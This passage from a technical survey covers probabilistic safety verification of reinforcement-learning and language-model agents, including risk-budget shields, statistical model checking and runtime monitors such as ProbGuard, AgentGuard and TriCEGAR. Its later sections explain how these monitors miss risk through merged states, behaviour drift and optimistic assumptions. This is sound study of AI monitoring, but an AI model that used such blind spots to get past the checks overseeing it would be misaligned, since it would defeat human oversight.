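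The first step is to compute, for each state, the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve. (The paper's pseudocode mistakenly prints a maximum here.) Interval iteration gives an upper bound on these probabilities. The bound is inductive as defined earlier, except that the Bellman operator now takes the safest action instead of the worst. The robot minimizes its risk by always driving slowly, which gives probabilities of 1/48 at start and 5/24 in the passage.

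The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at λ. At each move it chooses a probability for each action and a new budget for every state it might reach, subject to two rules:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below its lowest possible risk.

A crash state has a lowest risk of 1, so its budget is always 1. The probability of a crash is therefore at most λ. The argument is the same as for an inductive bound, except that the agent picks the values as it goes. The second rule ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget.

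Let λ be 0.05. If the robot leaves start by "fast", its risk is at least 0.5 · 5/24, or about 0.104, which exceeds λ. If it leaves by "slow", its risk can be as low as 0.021. The robot may also choose between the two at random, and it can keep its risk within λ if it picks "fast" with probability at most 0.35. If it picks "fast" with probability 0.35 and then returns from the passage, it has to drive slowly from then on.

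The robot can also save the budget by starting slowly. It then reaches the passage with a probability of only 0.1, so it can give the passage a budget of 0.5, which is enough to drive fast after every return to the start. The total risk of this behaviour is 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025, well within the threshold. A shield based only on the current position couldn't allow this, because the robot may drive fast at the start only if it has been there before.

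### What the guarantee covers

The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, from the first episode, provided that the model is finite, the transition probabilities that matter for safety are known, and λ is no lower than the lowest possible risk at the initial state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show that if some policy has a risk strictly below λ, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches that of the best policy that respects the threshold as the risk bounds become more accurate.

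The shield was tested in six environments with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05. The smallest had 81 states. The largest, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000, even though the shield ignored the coins, which don't affect safety. In all six, the shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly when the most direct route was too dangerous. It also earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a constraint but don't guarantee it.

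The threshold applies to each episode separately. In Pacman it was 0.01, so a ghost could still catch the agent in five of every 500 episodes on average.

The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities being correct. If the true chance of a crash in the passage is 0.3, as in the earlier example of a wrong estimate, the robot that drives fast with probability 0.35 at first, and slowly after any return, has a risk of 0.075 instead of 0.05. The shield would keep allowing this because its calculation does not use observed outcomes.

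### Thresholds on single actions

Many shields use a simpler rule that needs no budget. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library built on Storm. TempestPy computes the risk of each action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks every action whose risk exceeds the threshold. If the risk of every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least dangerous ones.

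This rule doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. With a threshold of 0.11, the robot may drive fast at start, because the risk is about 0.104 if it drives slowly from then on. But the shield applies the same test each time the robot returns, so the robot may drive fast every time. If it does, its risk is 0.125, above the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, but the shields enforce it only for each decision, not for the whole run. With a risk budget and λ = 0.11, the robot could drive fast the first time, but after a return its budget would be only 0.05.

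The simpler rule can still help a lot in practice. On a slippery grid next to lava, agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell into the lava only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent kept falling in after it had learned to reach the goal. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it works only for small models.

To save time, some shields look only a limited number of steps ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a task where the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, the more rewarding of which is risky. With a threshold of 0.05 and a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the final policy was unsafe with probability 0.401, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the probability was 0.

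### When the probabilities are unknown

All the methods with a firm guarantee need a known model. COOL-MC, predicate abstraction and the shield with a risk budget all take the transition probabilities as given. Brorholt and colleagues relax this assumption. The designer supplies only a list of possible transitions, and the program estimates their probabilities while the agent learns.

The estimates are ranges, as in an interval MDP. A cautious shield uses the worst probabilities in each range, so it blocks many actions at first and fewer as the ranges narrow. If it blocks too many, the agent never collects the data needed to show that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action, unrestricted by the shield, 5% of the time. This improves the estimates but removes any strict guarantee during training.

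The method was tested in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states, using a threshold of 0.05 and a new shield every 1,000 episodes. In an environment where a spacecraft-like agent must avoid a gravity well, the final policy crashed with a probability of about 0.04, compared with 0.992 without a shield. In an aircraft collision task, the collision probability was 0.083, above the threshold. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route. The shield had more data about this route than about the alternatives, so its worst-case estimates made the route look safer than it was relative to them, and the shield kept the agent on it.

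Other methods do without a model altogether. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, keep the idea of a risk budget but use a second neural network to estimate the lowest possible future cost. Their theorem bounds the expected cost of a run by

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the largest error of the estimate and γ is the discount factor, by which each later step counts for less. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound, so a budget of 0.05 becomes a guarantee of 0.25. Discounting weakens it further as a statement about crashes, because a crash after 100 steps counts for only about 0.37. And during training nobody knows how large Δ is.

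The measured results are better than the bound. On two of six simulated control tasks, ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training. On two more, it did so after a few steps. On the last two, which involve steering around hazards, it stayed close to the limit but sometimes exceeded it.

Two methods from late 2026 also replace the model with learned estimates. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the main one and switches to it when the estimated risk is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and reports much safer training than with a shield that looks only a step or so ahead. In both methods, underestimating the risk can let a dangerous action through. This is most likely early in training, when the agent has seen the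 least.

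## Testing a threshold by simulation

Statistical model checking runs a fixed policy many times, counts the runs that reach a bad state, and infers from the count whether the probability exceeds the threshold λ. The program only has to simulate the system, so it needs no list of states and very little memory. The verdict can be wrong with a small probability δ, which the tester chooses in advance (δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence).

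### How many runs an estimate needs

Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is enough for any system. If p is the true probability of failure and k is the number of independent runs, then

P(|observed share of failures − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for k gives k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs, regardless of how many states the model has. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many runs.

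Suppose the trained robot always drives slowly and crashes in 384 of 18,445 runs, or 2.08% of them. Its true crash probability is between 0.0108 and 0.0308 at 95% confidence. We can therefore accept that this probability is below a threshold of λ = 0.05, but we can't tell whether it is below λ = 0.03.

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary here because it allows for the worst case, a probability near 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. On the same data it runs from about 0.019 to 0.023, which also settles the question for λ = 0.03. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, and advises against using Hoeffding's bound for probabilities.

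They also found that many tools compute confidence intervals with textbook formulas that are wrong more often than the stated error rate. The most common formula calculates the interval's width from the variation in the data. If no run fails, there is no variation, so the interval has width zero even after only ten runs.

### Clean runs and rare failures

A test with no failures can support a threshold above zero. If the true failure probability were above λ, the probability of n runs without a failure would be below (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.001, this bound falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995, so that many runs without a failure support the threshold at 95% confidence. *SMC-ES* (2026), which synthesizes control policies, relies on a guarantee of this form. If the test finds no counterexample, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

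For λ = 10⁻⁶, the number of runs needed rises to about three million, which would take 35 days on one machine at one second per run. Hoeffding's bound with an error of 10⁻⁶ would require nearly two trillion runs.

Estimating a rare probability is harder than bounding it. An absolute error of 0.01 is too large to be useful when the probability is 10⁻⁶, so the tester needs to bound the relative error. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes roughly 400 million runs.

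The zero-failure test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half of what λ = 0.001 allows, gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

Extending a test after seeing a failure makes it less strict. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 4,742 runs. Suppose the tester instead plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 4,742. A policy right at the threshold now has two chances to pass, so it passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

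The same error occurs whenever a program recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after each batch and stops once the result looks good. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this error in most published methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities, invalidating their correctness proofs. The paper replaces the intervals with confidence sequences, which are wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the program can check the result any number of times.

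### Wald's sequential test

A threshold question doesn't require an estimate of the probability. If a policy crashes in most of its first 20 runs, there is little point in completing thousands more. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a test that decides after each run whether to stop, now called the sequential probability ratio test:

1. Choose a probability p₀ below λ and a probability p₁ above it. The two hypotheses are that the failure probability is at most p₀ and that it is at least p₁. Between them lies the indifference region, where the tester accepts either verdict.
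2. Choose α, the acceptable probability of rejecting a policy at or below p₀, and β, the acceptable probability of passing one at or above p₁.
3. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. After a failure, multiply it by p₁/p₀. After a clean run, multiply it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
4. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α or more, stop and report "unsafe". If it falls to β/(1 − α) or less, stop and report "safe". Otherwise, do another run.

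The ratio compares how well the two hypotheses explain the runs so far. A high ratio favours p₁. The overview *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) swaps the two decisions by mistake, so a program written from it would return the opposite verdicts. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) gives them correctly.

For the robot that always drives slowly, let λ = 0.05, p₀ = 0.03, p₁ = 0.07 and α = β = 0.05. A crash multiplies the ratio by 2.33 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.959. The limits are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.0526. Suppose the robot crashes on its 30th run and on no other:

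| Runs | Crashes | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.295 | continue |
| 30 | 1 | 0.688 | continue |
| 91 | 1 | 0.0527 | continue |
| 92 | 1 | 0.0505 | stop: safe |

Without the crash, the test would have stopped after 70 runs. Each crash requires about 20 more clean runs to offset it, and four crashes in the first four runs would have ended the test with the opposite conclusion. The test needs about 125 runs on average for this robot, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 300.

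Wald's limits are approximations, but they are safe enough in practice. In the example, neither error probability can exceed 5.3%. Legay and Delahaye report a case with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 in which the guaranteed limits on the error probabilities were 0.222 and 0.125. The error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 0.175 and 0.082.

In this example, a "safe" verdict is evidence only that the probability is below 0.07. To get evidence that the probability is below λ = 0.05, a tester has to set p₁ to 0.05. Narrowing the indifference region makes the test longer, and no finite number of runs is enough if the true probability equals λ. Simulation therefore can't prove λ = 0.125 for the robot that always drives fast, although PrIC3 could.

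### Neural drivers on the Racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied the technique to neural networks in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) and extended the experiments in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022). As in COOL-MC, the network picks an action in each state, but the program simulates runs instead of building the Markov chain.

The test case is Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car drives across a grid from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can change the car's horizontal and vertical speed by one unit each. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action fails and the car continues at its old speed. Each driver was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning.

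The program started each driver at rest in every cell of the map and estimated its crash probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The results form a heat map of the risk. On the smallest map, the best driver's crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the two larger maps, it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track. Since the confidence applies to each cell separately, the estimates for up to one cell in 20 may be off by more than 0.01.

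The heat maps also exposed faults that the usual measure of progress, the average reward during training, had hidden:

- Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one driver's average reward rose slightly. But in an area near the start, its probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
- A driver that always trained from the starting line of a ring-shaped track happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part. Training from random cells fixed this.
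- When actions failed with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, one driver did as well as possible only near the goal. Exhaustive model checking supplied the best achievable probabilities, which showed that the road was not entirely to blame.

To see how the method scales, Gros and colleagues refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map because the runs became longer. The number of runs depended more on how good the driver was. Drivers that crashed almost every time or almost never were quick to test, and mediocre drivers took the most runs. Testing every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 processor hours in total.

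### Testing agents without a formal model

The Racetrack method treats the network as a black box, but it still needs an executable formal model, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. Most reinforcement learning environments are ordinary programs rather than formal models. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues removed the need for a formal model with a tool that tests agents in any environment with the widely used Gymnasium interface.

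One study tested agents in eight environments, including simulated walking robots and an extended Racetrack, where the agent crashed into a wall with probability 0.08. It also compared training curves with separate test runs and found that the curves mostly lay outside the confidence intervals for the agent's real performance. During training, the agent takes exploratory actions and its policy keeps changing, so the curve doesn't measure the performance of any single policy. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also requires fresh runs after learning has finished, and its guarantee holds regardless of how the agents learned.

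PyDSMC uses the textbook formulas unless the user asks for sound ones, which matters for safety. For an agent avoiding obstacles, the published table gives a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, which met the tool's precision requirement after 1,000 runs. Even if all 1,000 runs were free of collisions, they would only support the claim that the collision probability is below about 0.003.

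### Runs without a fixed length

The question about λ concerns a crash at any time, but every simulated run has to stop eventually. The robot's runs can stop at "done" because nothing can happen afterwards. In general, the program has to recognize when the process has entered a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no bad state. Budde and colleagues note that this can require storing as many states as the model has, which simulation is meant to avoid. Most benchmark models avoid the problem because their runs end in single states that lead only to themselves.

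A simpler solution is to cut off long runs, as the Racetrack study did after 10,000 steps. This is probably harmless for a car on a small track, but it would make the estimate far too low for the parked robot from the section on value iteration. A vehicle hits that robot with probability 10⁻⁷ per step, so only about one run in 1,000 would record a collision within 10,000 steps, although the true probability is 0.5.

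The cut-off is safe if the tester counts unfinished runs as crashes. About 99.8% of the parked robot's runs would be unfinished, so the tester would be right not to call the robot safe. Alternatively, the tester can include the time limit in the claim and bound the probability of a crash within 10,000 steps.

### Why simulation can't bound the worst policy

A simulator must choose an action in every state, so its result applies only to the policy that makes those choices. Many tools accept MDPs and choose actions at random. For the robot, random choices give a crash probability of about 0.068. A tester using the threshold λ = 0.1 would conclude that the model is safe, even though a robot that always drives fast crashes with probability 0.125.

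Trying many policies helps, but storing each one as a table would take too much memory, so lightweight strategy sampling represents each policy by a single number. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses 32-bit integers. In each state, a hash function scrambles the integer and a description of the state into a new number, which the program uses to pick an action. The same integer always gives the same action in the same state, so it defines a memoryless, deterministic policy. At least one memoryless, deterministic policy always has the highest possible probability of reaching a bad state.

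If one sampled policy has a crash probability above λ, so does the worst policy, and the threshold is refuted. The statistics need two precautions:

- **Many tests.** With 10,000 policies and 95% confidence for each, up to 500 intervals could be wrong. Dividing δ by the number of policies fixes this at a moderate price. Under Hoeffding's bound, each policy then needs 64,497 runs instead of 18,445.
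- **Selection.** Suppose 1,000 policies all have a crash probability of 0.1, and each gets 100 runs. With probability 86%, at least one of them crashes 20 times or more. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use one set of runs to pick promising policies and a new set to evaluate them.

Neither precaution can prove that the probability stays below the threshold, because the program may have missed the dangerous policy. If a crash requires one particular choice in each of 20 states with two actions, only about one policy in a million makes all of them. A sample of 10,000 policies would include one about 1% of the time. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that working out how likely the sample is to contain an optimal policy would essentially solve the original problem.

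The method was tested on problems with several competing goals, sampling fewer than 10,000 policies each time. On a model derived from Racetrack with about 720 million states, it finished in 56 to 77 seconds, while exhaustive checking ran for more than an hour without a result. But on one model with 40.6 million states, its results fell short of the best achievable trade-offs by a factor of 44 to 117, depending on the settings.

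Simulation can bound the worst policy's probability of reaching a bad state if the program records more than the outcome of each run. Kueffner and colleagues count where each action leads in each state and use these counts to bound the values in the Bellman operator. The resulting value iteration gives bounds that hold for every policy at the chosen confidence level. On average, their tool needed one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

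The program now has to store statistics for individual states, which removes the main advantage of simulation. It also needs a list of the possible transitions, or at least a lower bound on their probabilities, because any finite set of runs could miss a rare transition.

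## Language-model agents: Markov models built from recorded behaviour

Nobody writes down transition probabilities for a language-model agent that repairs software or answers customers, so researchers estimate them from records of its runs. The agent's state would have to include the whole conversation so far, which means the agent almost never enters the same state twice. Researchers therefore group similar situations together and estimate a small Markov model, which they can check against a threshold.

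Such work is still rare. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, searched six databases in May 2026 for studies on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of language-model agents' plans. They screened 71 records and included 38, on topics ranging from translating requirements into logic to blocking single actions. Seven of the survey's nine main claims received the lowest grade for certainty, and each rests on only one or two studies. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature form of enforcement, but their main figure for it, a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour, comes from a single study of a system called ProbGuard.

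### How ProbGuard builds its chain

Wang and Wei (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to reach a bad state. One of their examples is a household agent that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

1. An expert defines the bad states and a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away longer than the limit". The answers together form a symbol. Three conditions give at most eight symbols, however complicated the real situation is.
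2. The program records runs of the agent, translates them into sequences of symbols and counts the transitions. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", so this transition gets a probability of about 0.168.
3. PRISM computes the probability of never reaching a bad state from each symbol.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up this probability for the current symbol. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor raises an alert. It can then stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

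An alert at θ = 0.9 means the estimated risk exceeds λ = 0.1. This risk is measured from the agent's current symbol, whereas λ has so far applied to the initial state.

A transition that never occurred in the records may still be possible, so ProbGuard normally adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. For example, if a symbol has three possible successors, one of them a crash, and the agent left the symbol 30 times without crashing, the crash still gets a probability of 1/33.

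Some rules depend on time, such as stopping within ten seconds of seeing a yellow light. For these, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats running out of time as a bad state.

The records already contain the agent's choices, so a model built from them estimates the induced Markov chain and covers only the policy that produced the records.

### The driving and household experiments

Wang and Wei first tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They learned each chain from 30 runs and measured how many seconds before a violation the first alert came:

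| Rule the car broke | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
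| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation, but at θ = 0.7 the false-alarm rate was 100%, so the warning of 38.66 seconds is of little use. Only θ = 0.3 separated safe runs from unsafe ones, and three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. This setting is also very lenient because it corresponds to λ = 0.7, so a car with an estimated 60% risk of a violation would not trigger an alert.

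The household experiments did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which carried out tasks in a simulated home. Wang and Wei again recorded 30 runs for each task.

| Response to an alert | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
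| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, mostly by stopping the agent before it could do anything. Adding a warning worked much better, because the agent kept about 80% of its original completion rate while unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, the figure the survey cites.

If the learned chains were exact, stopping the agent would keep the unsafe rate at or below 1 − θ. A run either starts with a risk of at most 1 − θ, which stopping can only reduce, or ends immediately. The measured rates of 2.60% and 5.20% are well below their respective limits of 10% and 30%. This only weakly supports the chains, because even a poor monitor would meet the limits if it stopped most runs.

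### What the statistical guarantee covers

Wang and Wei also prove that the computed probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, provided that the agent's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen symbols and the program has recorded enough runs. They use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

The number of runs depends on how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities affect the result. For the parked robot from the section on value iteration, estimating the chance of being hit as 2 · 10⁻⁷ per step instead of 10⁻⁷ raises the computed risk from 0.5 to about 0.67. The driving chains have the same problem, because the car stays in the same symbol more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and Wei found that an error in their transition probabilities could grow by a factor of 10⁷ to 10⁸. Keeping the final error below 0.1 would require transition probabilities accurate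 to within 10⁻⁸ or better.

The driving chains therefore use the raw frequencies, without adding 1 to the counts. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being monitored and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The household chains need 530 to about 100,000 runs for the stronger guarantee. Since the experiments used 30 runs per chain, neither guarantee applies to the measured results.

Counting failures also takes 185 runs to reach this accuracy under Hoeffding's bound. The chain can't estimate the risk from the initial state any better, because a chain based on raw frequencies always reproduces the share of recorded runs that reached a bad state, provided all the runs begin with the same symbol and continue to the end. This holds because each run enters a symbol as often as it leaves it, apart from the run's first and last symbols, so the counts balance in the same way as the visit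 counts in a Farkas certificate.

This holds even if the symbols are badly chosen. A tester who wants only the overall risk could skip the chain and count failures. The chain is useful for estimating the risk partway through a run, and that estimate does depend on the symbols.

### A merged state that hides a risk

Suppose an agent edits a database, and the bad state is losing data. In 80 of 100 recorded runs, the agent makes a backup first and loses nothing. In the other 20, it edits without a backup, and ten of those runs lose data. The symbols are "start", "backup", "editing", "done" and "data lost", so "editing" covers editing both with and without a backup.

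In the learned chain, the probability of reaching data loss from "editing" is 0.1. The probability from the start is also 0.1, which is correct for the recorded runs. But the true risk from "editing" is 0 with a backup and 0.5 without one. A monitor based on this chain that alerts when the risk exceeds λ = 0.2 therefore never alerts, even in the 20 runs without a backup, half of which end in data loss.

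The risk computed from the chain is also wrong if the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a new version skips the backup in 60% of runs, and someone updates the chain's first step to match. The computed risk is still 0.1, because both routes lead to the same "editing" symbol, but the true risk is now 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3.

Merging states is less dangerous when the original model is known. Chadha and Viswanathan's method, like predicate abstraction, assumes the worst case for merged states, so "editing" would have a risk of 0.5. A learned chain instead averages the two situations, and there is no original model to check it against.

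Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an unsuitable choice of symbols. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that tests for some of these errors. One test compares how well the next symbol can be predicted from the current symbol and from the last two. It subtracts two points for each additional parameter the longer memory needs. In the database example, the longer memory improves the fit by about 37 points, so the test detects the problem unless the longer memory needs 19 or more additional parameters.

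However, this test looks back only one more step. If the agent always reads a log file just before editing, the last two symbols are "reading" and "editing" whether or not there is a backup, so the test detects no difference. TraceToChain also has a test that compares how long the chain and the real runs take to finish. The program passed its own checks on seven sets of controlled data, but its developers have not yet tried it on the full records of two well-known agent benchmarks.

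Another approach lets the records determine the states. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assign symbols to an agent's actions and their results. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the runs in a tree and merges two points only if similar behaviour follows them. With enough runs of both kinds, it would keep "editing with a backup" and "editing without one" as separate states, even though they have the same symbol and even if the agent reads a log file between the backup and the edit. This works only if the difference shows up in the records. If data loss is so rare that no run contains it, the two kinds of editing look the same.

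### When the deployed agent behaves differently

A verdict from recorded behaviour also depends on the agent continuing to behave the same way. A new language model, a revised prompt, a different mix of tasks or ProbGuard's own warnings can change the transition probabilities. After a warning, the agent behaves differently from how it did in the original runs, which contained no warnings, so the chain no longer gives its risk. The change may well be an improvement, but measuring it requires new runs.

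*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent runs. The system intercepts the agent's tool calls, translates them into transitions between developer-defined states, and updates an MDP after each transition. It periodically passes the MDP to Storm and shows the results to a person or triggers an automatic response. The MDP's actions are the tools, so it leaves the agent's choice of tool open and gives probabilities only for what happens after each choice. For example, running a set of tests may lead to "passed", "failed" or "timed out".

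Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. This was a proof of concept, and Koohestani did not measure how accurate AgentGuard's probabilities were or how many failures it predicted.

Continuous updating can still react too slowly. Suppose an agent failed in ten of its first 1,000 runs, and a new version fails in ten of the next 50. If the program pools all the counts, it estimates a failure probability of about 0.019, although the new version's observed rate is 0.2. Giving more weight to recent runs would help, but the estimate would rest on less data.

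The later *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to define states by hand. It learns a tree of conditions from the records, choosing those that best predict which tool the agent will use next. This criterion is questionable for safety. In the database example, the agent uses the same editing tool with or without a backup, so the criterion gives no basis for separating the two situations.

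Koohestani and colleagues designed TriCEGAR to split states that turn out to be too broad, but they haven't built that part yet. They tested the prototype on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal runs of a simple agent that reads and writes files. It detected unusual run lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but it gave many false alarms for the ratios. They suspect that some of the states were too broad.

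Two other design choices make TriCEGAR's results optimistic. It treats any transition missing from the records as impossible, so a failure that hasn't happened yet has probability 0. It also computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, both under the best possible choice of tools. For the robot with λ = 0.05, the lowest crash probability is 1/48, so there would be no warning even if the robot always drove fast and crashed with probability 0.125. Bounding the failure probability of the worst policy would require computing the highest probability of failure.

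### Carrying estimation error into the verdict

All these systems treat estimated probabilities as exact. An interval MDP instead gives each transition a range of probabilities, such as a 95% confidence interval. The Bellman operator then takes the worst action and the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. It finds these probabilities by giving each successor the lowest value in its range, then adding the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until it reaches the top of its range, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

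Suppose 50 recorded trips through the robot's passage led to 10 crashes, 20 returns to the start and 20 finished jobs. The other transition probabilities are known.

| Successor of passage | Estimate | 95% range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 0.2 | 0.100 to 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.100 |
| start | 0.4 | 0.264 to 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.352 |
| done | 0.4 | 0.264 to 0.548 | 0.264 | 0.548 |

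With the estimates, the maximum crash probability from start is 0.125, which would pass at λ = 0.15. With the ranges, it is between 0.061 and 0.21. The data therefore support calling the robot safe for λ = 0.25 and unsafe for λ = 0.05, but they leave λ = 0.15 undecided. After 1,000 trips with the same proportions, the upper limit falls to about 0.142, so the robot can be called safe for λ = 0.15. The confidence that all three ranges are right may be as low as 85%, so 95% confidence in all three together requires wider ranges.

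TraceToChain already calculates intervals for the transition probabilities of language-model agents, so a program could build an interval model from its output. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) apply worst-case reasoning to a different kind of uncertainty. Their security rules depend on unreliable components, such as a detector for personal information, whose errors may be correlated. Their method computes an upper bound on the risk that holds for any correlation. For example, if a leak requires two detectors to fail, each with probability 0.1, the risk is 0.01 when failures are independent but can be as high as 0.1 when they aren't.

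Ranges don't solve the problem of merged states, because more data narrows them around the wrong value. If the database agent makes 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the 95% range for the probability of data loss after "editing" narrows to between 0.082 and 0.120, which excludes both true values, 0 and 0.5.

### Treating generated text as a Markov chain

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and for each text so far it gives a probability for every possible next token. With access to these probabilities, one can build a Markov chain without recording any runs. If each state is the complete text so far, the next state depends only on the current one, and the transition probabilities are known exactly.

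The difficulty is the number of possible texts, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2 · 10²² continuations of just five tokens. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb reduce this number with a tool called LLMChecker. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k tokens. All the remaining probability goes to a single final state. In a test on 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had more than 90% of the probability on average for the Gemma models, while Llama 2 spread its probability more widely.

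Suppose the next token has four possible values, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and α is 0.8. The tool keeps the first two, which have a total probability of 0.85, and drops the other two, which total 0.15. If the probabilities are the same at the next step, the tree keeps 0.85² = 0.7225 of the probability and drops 0.2775.

Now suppose the texts in the tree with some unwanted property have a total probability of 0.01. As in partial exploration, this is a lower bound on the true probability, and counting all the dropped texts as bad gives an upper bound of 0.01 + 0.2775 = 0.2875. The tree therefore shows that the true probability is above a threshold of λ = 0.005, but can't show that it is below λ = 0.1.

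Gross and colleagues report only the probability found inside the tree, which they correctly describe as exact for the truncated process. It is a lower bound for the real language model, provided that the final state for dropped tokens doesn't count as having the property. For example, with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five tokens, they computed a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B would continue a sentence about a player with text that leaned towards male terms. If the limit of k = 15 never applied, the tree kept at least 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the total probability, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71. If the limit did apply, the upper end could be higher.

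A result of 0 therefore doesn't show that the language model never produces the unwanted text. Keeping more tokens gives a better bound, but the computation required grows quickly. For Gemma-2B and two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result from 0.004 to 0.005 and increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues used the same truncation in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (October 2026) to study how likely language models are to produce harmful text. They built trees of up to eight tokens, with α = 0.99 and k = 2, and had another language model judge whether each continuation was harmful. They calculated the probability of a harmful continuation by adding the probabilities of all those labelled harmful.

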